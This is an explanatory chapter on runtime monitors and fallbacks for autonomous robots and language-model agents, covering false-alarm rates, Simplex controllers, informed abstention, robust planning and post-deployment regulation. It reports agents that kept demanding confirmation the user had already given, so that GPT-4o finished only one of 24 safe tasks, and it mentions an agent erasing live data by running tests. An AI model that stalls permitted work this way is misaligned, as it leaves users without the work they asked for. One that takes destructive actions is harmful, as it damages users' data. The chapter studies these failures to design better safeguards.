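When an assumption is rarely violated, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the sensors' detection distance is too short at one crossing in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm at 2% of the other crossings. In 100,000 crossings, it detects 95 of the 100 violations and raises 1,998 false alarms at the other 99,900 crossings. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are real.

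In general, if $p$ is the share of crossings with a violation, $d$ the share of violations detected and $f$ the rate of false alarms at other crossings, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The same monitor gives very different results as violations become rarer:

| Crossings with a violation | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |
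| 0.01% | 0.5% |

This affects how designers should read test results. In the block-arranging study, the researchers altered the camera in 20 of the 30 test runs, which is a sensible way to collect enough failures. But a monitor whose alarms are usually correct in such a test may give mostly false alarms in a warehouse where the camera fails once a month. The crossing robot's monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate, for half of its alarms to be real when one crossing in 1,000 has a violation.

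Adding monitors makes false alarms more frequent. If a robot has 20 checkers and each gives a false alarm at 2% of crossings, independently of the others, at least one does so at $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ of crossings. If 800 such robots each crossed 20 streets an hour and asked a person for help after every alarm, they would make nearly 90 unnecessary requests a minute, more than twice what the support staff in the earlier example could handle. Assumption-alignment tracking avoids this by combining the results of all its checkers into one forecast, so a single false result need not matter.

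The robot can also check twice in succession and raise an alarm only if both checks detect a violation. If the checks' errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, and 69% of alarms are real when violations occur at one crossing in 1,000. However, the share of violations that the monitor misses rises from 5% to almost 10%. If a smear on the lens caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause a second, so checking twice won't help.

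### What monitors themselves assume

Each type of monitor could detect that wet leaves are making the crossing robot's wheels slip, but only under certain conditions:

| Monitor | Condition for detecting the problem |
|---|---|
| Alignment checker | One of the checkers compares how far the wheels turn with how far the robot moves |
| Progress checker | The robot has already crossed slowly, and therefore has already taken the risk |
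| Surprise test | The robot compares its predicted position with its actual one, and does not look only at cars |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The camera shows the ground, and wet leaves look unlike anything in the training images |
| Check of the operational design domain | The domain includes road grip, and the robot can measure it |
| Learned risk model | The state includes grip, and the recorded runs include slippery streets |

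Monitors that need no list of assumptions can still miss a factor that the agent's design left out, because they rely on a model, a set of past runs or a choice of signals, any of which may omit the same factor. The progress checker depends least on the cause of a problem, since it detects slow crossings whatever the reason, but it can do so only after the crossing has slowed.

All these monitors also depend on correct and recent signals, thresholds that suit the present conditions, and alarms that reach someone or something able to respond in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail. It recommends that designers specify what happens when a monitor stops working, and that essential protection on the robot keep running if a remote monitoring service stops.

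A single fault can disable both the agent and its monitor. If the crossing robot uses the same camera to detect cars and to estimate visibility, and the picture freezes on a clear, empty street, the robot will miss an approaching car while visibility still looks excellent. A second sensor of a different type would help, as would a check that successive images differ.

Designers can find some of these weaknesses by breaking an assumption on purpose and checking whether the alarm goes off. Moving one block during a trial would have shown that the Sawyer robot's checker for moving objects did not work. Designers could test the crossing robot on a closed street by freezing the camera image, covering the lens or wetting the wheels. Such tests also show how long the alarm takes, which determines whether the robot still has time to act on it.

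## Responding to a broken assumption and redesigning the agent

When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the agent needs a response that does not rely on that assumption. In the first seconds it can use only responses its designers prepared, such as switching to a simpler controller, stopping safely or calling a person. Later the designers can change the agent so that the same condition no longer causes a failure.

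### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers often organise the immediate response as a *Simplex architecture*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network that nobody can prove safe.
- The *high-assurance controller* may perform less well, but engineers design it to keep the machine stable and safe.
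- The *decision module* checks the actions that the high-performance controller proposes. If an action may lead to unsafe behaviour, the module switches to the high-assurance controller. It can switch back once the machine is safe and stable.

The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground with a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

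The module has to switch to the backup while it can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a safe state *recoverable* if the backup can take over there and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Designers commonly add a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

Suppose the crossing robot's backup simply brakes, and has to stop the robot before it rolls off the kerb. With the earlier friction model, the module should switch when

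$$d - v\,\Delta t < \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the kerb, $v\,\Delta t$ is how far the robot travels between checks, and the right-hand side is its stopping distance. At 2 metres per second and a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, the robot needs up to 0.41 metres to stop. With ten checks a second, it travels 0.20 metres between checks. The module therefore switches when the kerb is less than 0.61 metres away, which leaves at least 0.41 metres for braking.

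This works whatever made the robot head for the kerb. A learned policy might have mistaken a shadow for pavement, and the module would stop the robot even if no designer had thought of shadows. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the capable controller. The design is safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly. The robot needs 0.68 metres to stop on wet leaves with a friction coefficient of 0.3, so it rolls 7 to 27 centimetres past the kerb. If an overheated processor halves the rate of checks, braking may start with only 0.21 metres left.

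Some designs don't require engineers to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this step. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The module that runs these checks examines a whole sequence of commands before allowing it, and uses a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The check needs a model that predicts where the commands will lead, and that model may leave out wet leaves too.

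### Stopping, handing over and asking

An agent without a second controller can still stop, hand over to a person, or ask before it continues. Each response needs different conditions:

| Response | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop | The machine is safe where it stands and does not endanger or block anyone |
| Hand over | A person is free, is paying attention and has enough time to act |
| Ask | The agent detects that something is missing, the task can wait, and the answer is right |

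Stopping did not meet the second part of its condition in the San Francisco power outage, when stationary Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles. Rule-makers have not settled the matter. In April 2026, experts drafting United Nations rules on automated driving proposed dropping an explanation of how different vehicles fall back to a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they had not fully explored the differences.

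A safe stop can be hard to choose. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot slows down when radiation passes a first threshold, and at a second it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. The paper presents the lower speed as a way to limit exposure, but a robot that covers the same stretch at half speed receives twice the dose. Halting there adds to the dose until help arrives. The robot also ignores its operator in both modes, to prevent unsafe overrides, so the operator cannot drive it out if the radiation sensor reads too high.

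Handing control to a person depends on their attention as well as their presence. The operator in the Tempe crash was in the driver's seat but not watching the road. A remote worker may be alert but still have hundreds of other machines waiting.

### Abstention in language-model agents

A language-model agent can often pause safely because a database or an inbox stays as it is while the agent waits. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents seldom pause because common benchmarks reward only completed tasks. An agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checks it.

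They propose *informed abstention*, a pause that blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. Three kinds of gap call for it:

- **Missing information.** A user writes "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent asks for exactly those details.
- **An unconfirmed state.** The agent cannot tell whether its last action worked. It makes one limited check, then continues or hands over to a person.
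- **Missing approval.** The next step would make a commitment or a major change that the user has not approved. The agent describes the step and asks.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared three versions of seven agents: one without any policy on pausing, one whose instructions included such a policy, and one with a separate program that checked every tool call before it ran. The program looked for required details, confirmed the current state and used a second language model to judge whether the user had given approval. The test had 120 hazardous scenarios from personnel and computer administration, and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied the missing item. The table gives results for five of the agents, in per cent:

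| Model | Hazards blocked: no policy | Instructions | Program | Safe tasks done: no policy | Instructions | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 4.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 63.3 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 91.7 |

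The instructions made GPT-4o much safer, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checking program blocked the most hazards for every model. The paper also describes the program as far more usable than instructions alone, which is true for most of the models but not for Llama, which completed 18 safe tasks with the program and 20 with the instructions.

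Each of the 24 safe tasks counts for 4.2 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence. The 144 scenarios are variations on 24 that people wrote, so they are less varied than 144 separately written scenarios would be. The large drop for GPT-4o is still hard to explain by chance.

The program can enforce only what its designers listed for each tool. It would catch a missing employee number but not the off-centre sound balance in the AirPods task, because no tool requires that setting. A rule that demands approval for deleting a database might also miss an agent that erases live data by running a test suite. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think listing the requirements is manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds of different ones.

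### Planning for the worst model in a set

Designers can also prepare for errors in the agent's model before any alarm goes off. A *robust MDP* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of possible ones, $\mathcal{P}$. The solver looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

Planning with imprecise probabilities goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, according to *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020).

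Suppose the crossing robot can cross a street or take a footbridge. With the same rewards as before, crossing is worth $1-21p$ on average, where $p$ is the failure probability. The bridge takes longer and is worth 0.4. The designers' best estimate of $p$ is 1%, but they accept it could be as high as 4%.

| Action | Value if $p$ = 1% | Value if $p$ = 4% | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
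| Cross | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Bridge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With an ordinary MDP, which uses the best estimate, the policy is to cross. With the robust MDP, the policy is to take the bridge, which gives up 0.39 per trip if the best estimate was right. If the designers had set the upper end of the range below about 2.9%, the robust policy would also have been to cross.

The last column shows another way to allow for model error. *Regret* is how far an action's value falls below that of the best action under the same model. Over the same range of probabilities, crossing has the smaller maximum regret, so a designer who minimises it would cross.

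For tasks with many steps, designers often let the worst case vary separately for each state and action. Value iteration then needs only one change, a minimum over the possible probabilities:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \right]$$

This keeps the calculation manageable but can make the agent too cautious. The doughnut truck would plan as though the gang were waiting on whichever road it chose, even though the gang cannot be on two roads at once.

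Robust planning also covers only the errors that somebody put into the set. Suppose the footbridge is icy and the robot falls on 5% of trips, at a cost of 20 each time. The bridge is then worth

$$0.95 \times 0.4 - 0.05 \times 20 = -0.62$$

which is far below even the worst value for crossing. The robust policy still takes the bridge, because the designers gave a range to the danger they knew about and a fixed value to the alternative. An action whose risks nobody has considered looks certain, so planning for the worst case can steer an agent towards it.

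### Finding a missing state variable from human feedback

The robot needs a new state variable to determine when crossing is dangerous, because a wider range of probabilities does not provide that information. The people who supervise the robot may already be using the right variable, and Basich and colleagues developed a way to find such variables from the supervisors' answers.

It builds on the *competence-aware system* that Basich, Svegliato and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). For each action, the agent also chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

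1. A person performs the action.
2. The agent asks for approval and then acts.
3. The agent acts while a person watches, ready to take over.
4. The agent acts alone.

The agent learns how people respond at each level and chooses the level with the lowest total cost, including the person's time. It needs permission to try a level that its current rules forbid.

Suppose a delivery robot asks to open closed doors, and a supervisor approves half of the requests and refuses the other half. The robot's state records only that a door is closed, so the answers look random. If the supervisor is consistent, the answers must depend on something the state leaves out. Adding each door's weight to the state reveals that the supervisor approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one.

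Basich and colleagues call a state *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, the robot cannot predict the answer with enough confidence:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \hat{\lambda}(\sigma \mid s, a) \le 1-\delta$$

Here $\sigma$ is a possible response, $\hat{\lambda}$ is the robot's estimate of its probability and $\delta$ is a tolerance that the designers choose. The state $s$ includes the robot's current level of autonomy, and the action $a$ includes the level at which it wants to act. For the closed door, the highest probability is 50%. The search for a missing variable then goes as follows:

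1. Pick an indiscriminate state in which the robot has tried the action in question at least a set number of times.
2. Split all recorded feedback into training data and validation data.
3. Rank the features that the robot can measure but does not yet use, by how strongly each correlates with the feedback in this state.
4. Add each of the top candidates to the state in turn, and train a new predictor of the person's responses.
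5. Compare the predictors on the validation data.
6. Accept the best candidate only if it improves accuracy by a set amount and does not make any other state indiscriminate.
7. Add the feature to the state and update the model that the robot uses to plan.

In an invented set of 40 requests, the supervisor approved all 20 for light doors and refused all 20 for heavy ones. Of the light doors, 15 were blue and 5 red, while 5 of the heavy doors were blue and 15 red. The correlation with approval is 1 for size and 0.5 for colour, so the robot tries size first. If every light door had been blue and every heavy one red, both correlations would have been 1, and the robot could not have used these records to separate the effect of size from that of colour.

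Basich and colleagues tested the method in a simulated campus where a robot delivered packages. At first, the robot's state recorded the traffic at crosswalks and whether a door was open. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. Door colour and street type were decoys, and in one building door colour matched door size exactly. The supervisor's response was random 5% of the time. The robot needed at least 30 examples before it examined a state, used 75% of the data for training and tried one candidate feature at a time.

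The paper gives $\delta$ as 0.95, which cannot be right under its definition. With four possible responses, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so that probability could not fall to 5% in any state. The researchers probably meant that the robot should be 95% confident.

In ten trials, this robot was compared with an ordinary one that could not add features. When the start and destination changed every time, the robot that added features came to use the best level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states, while the ordinary robot improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, the ordinary robot used the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the other robot, although it had received over 100 more responses. The robot that added features also predicted its own costs almost exactly by the end, and it never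 added a decoy. On the fixed route, however, it used only one crosswalk and so never discovered that visibility mattered.

The method can find factors that a test of the Markov property misses, such as visibility that changes at random before every crossing. A supervisor who refused crossings in fog would still seem inconsistent. If fog affected 10% of crossings, the supervisor would approve 90% of requests, which is below the 95% threshold, so the robot would search for a missing variable. If fog affected only 2%, the supervisor would approve 98% and the robot would not search. The method can therefore miss rare dangers even when the supervisor knows about them.

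It has other limits:

- The robot must already be able to measure the feature. If it has no way to measure a door's size, it may settle for colour, which could mislead it in the next building.
- The supervisor must be consistent. If one supervisor approves every door and another refuses every door, the robot may conclude that the time of day matters, when the real difference is who is on duty.
- The supervisor must know what the robot cannot do. A supervisor who has never thought of wet leaves will approve crossings on them, and the feedback will look perfectly consistent.
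- The ranking considers each feature separately, as the paper describes it, so a feature that matters only in combination with another may rank low.

The simulation also gave the robot a few clearly defined features, such as door size. A real robot has camera images, and would first have to learn that door size is something to measure.

### Updating the safety argument

A new variable or a new part can affect more than the problem it was meant to solve. Designers who want to trace the effects can use an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose to keep this argument up to date with data from operation. For the crossing robot on wet leaves, their process would work like this:

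1. Before deployment, engineers link the claim "the robot crosses within six seconds" to a monitor that times every crossing.
2. In autumn some crossings take nine seconds. The system marks the claim as reopened and attaches the record.
3. Engineers sort the related claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. The limit on the width of the street is unaffected. The detection distance of 85 metres is no longer enough, because a nine-second crossing requires 125. The claim that the robot can stop before the kerb is uncertain, because it also depends on grip.
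4. They decide which claims need a new proof, simulation or review, and set priorities by cost and importance for safety.
5. When they have the new evidence, they update the argument and adjust the monitor.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. It automatically rewrites sections of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but engineers still link a second tool's results by hand. The rest has not been built, so its performance in operation is unknown. The process also depends on someone having linked the claim to a monitor.

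Step 3 matters because each possible fix relies on something new:

| Fix for wet leaves | New assumption |
|---|---|
| Require a detection distance of 125 metres everywhere | The robot can wait longer at the kerb without blocking a ramp, and the support staff can answer more requests |
| Measure grip on the pavement before each crossing | The road is no more slippery than the pavement |
| Fit softer tyres | Somebody replaces them before the tread wears down |

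Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, but this works only if someone marks the right area in time. The instructions that stopped GPT-4o from acting without approval were a success when judged by hazards alone, which shows the danger of testing only the original problem. Engineers therefore need to repeat the hazard analysis after a fix and test ordinary tasks as well as the one that failed.

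### Approving planned changes in advance

In regulated industries, a fix may also need official approval, which can leave a known fault in use for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Its final guidance for devices that use AI, published in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

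A company that sells software for reading X-rays could plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner, and commit in advance to a test and a minimum accuracy. Such a plan suits assumptions that the company already expects to fail. If the software turns out to rely on something nobody had considered, the repair will probably fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

### Legal duties after deployment

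Regulators increasingly require companies to look for such problems after a product is on the market. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and delayed many of its rules. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts.

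The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the date as 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those deadlines.

Sources disagree about whether the monitoring duty already applies to some companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists this duty and the duty to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some systems in regulated products. FPF's timeline does not give the monitoring duty a separate starting date. For machinery, which includes many robots, the Commission must now write the monitoring and reporting duties into the machinery rules instead, and these additions should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

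A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must also record safety data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Monitoring in service lets regulators learn about conditions that no test included, but what they learn depends heavily on what manufacturers choose to measure.

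The forum added identical rules to two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the forum's working party gave January 2027 as the target.

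The drafters already foresee at least two rounds of amendments. One open question is whether the term "other road user" should include animals. The draft listed animal behaviours that a vehicle must handle. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, when experts discussed the definition in May 2026, some asked whether including animals would require vehicles to respond to insects. The experts left the decision for a later meeting.
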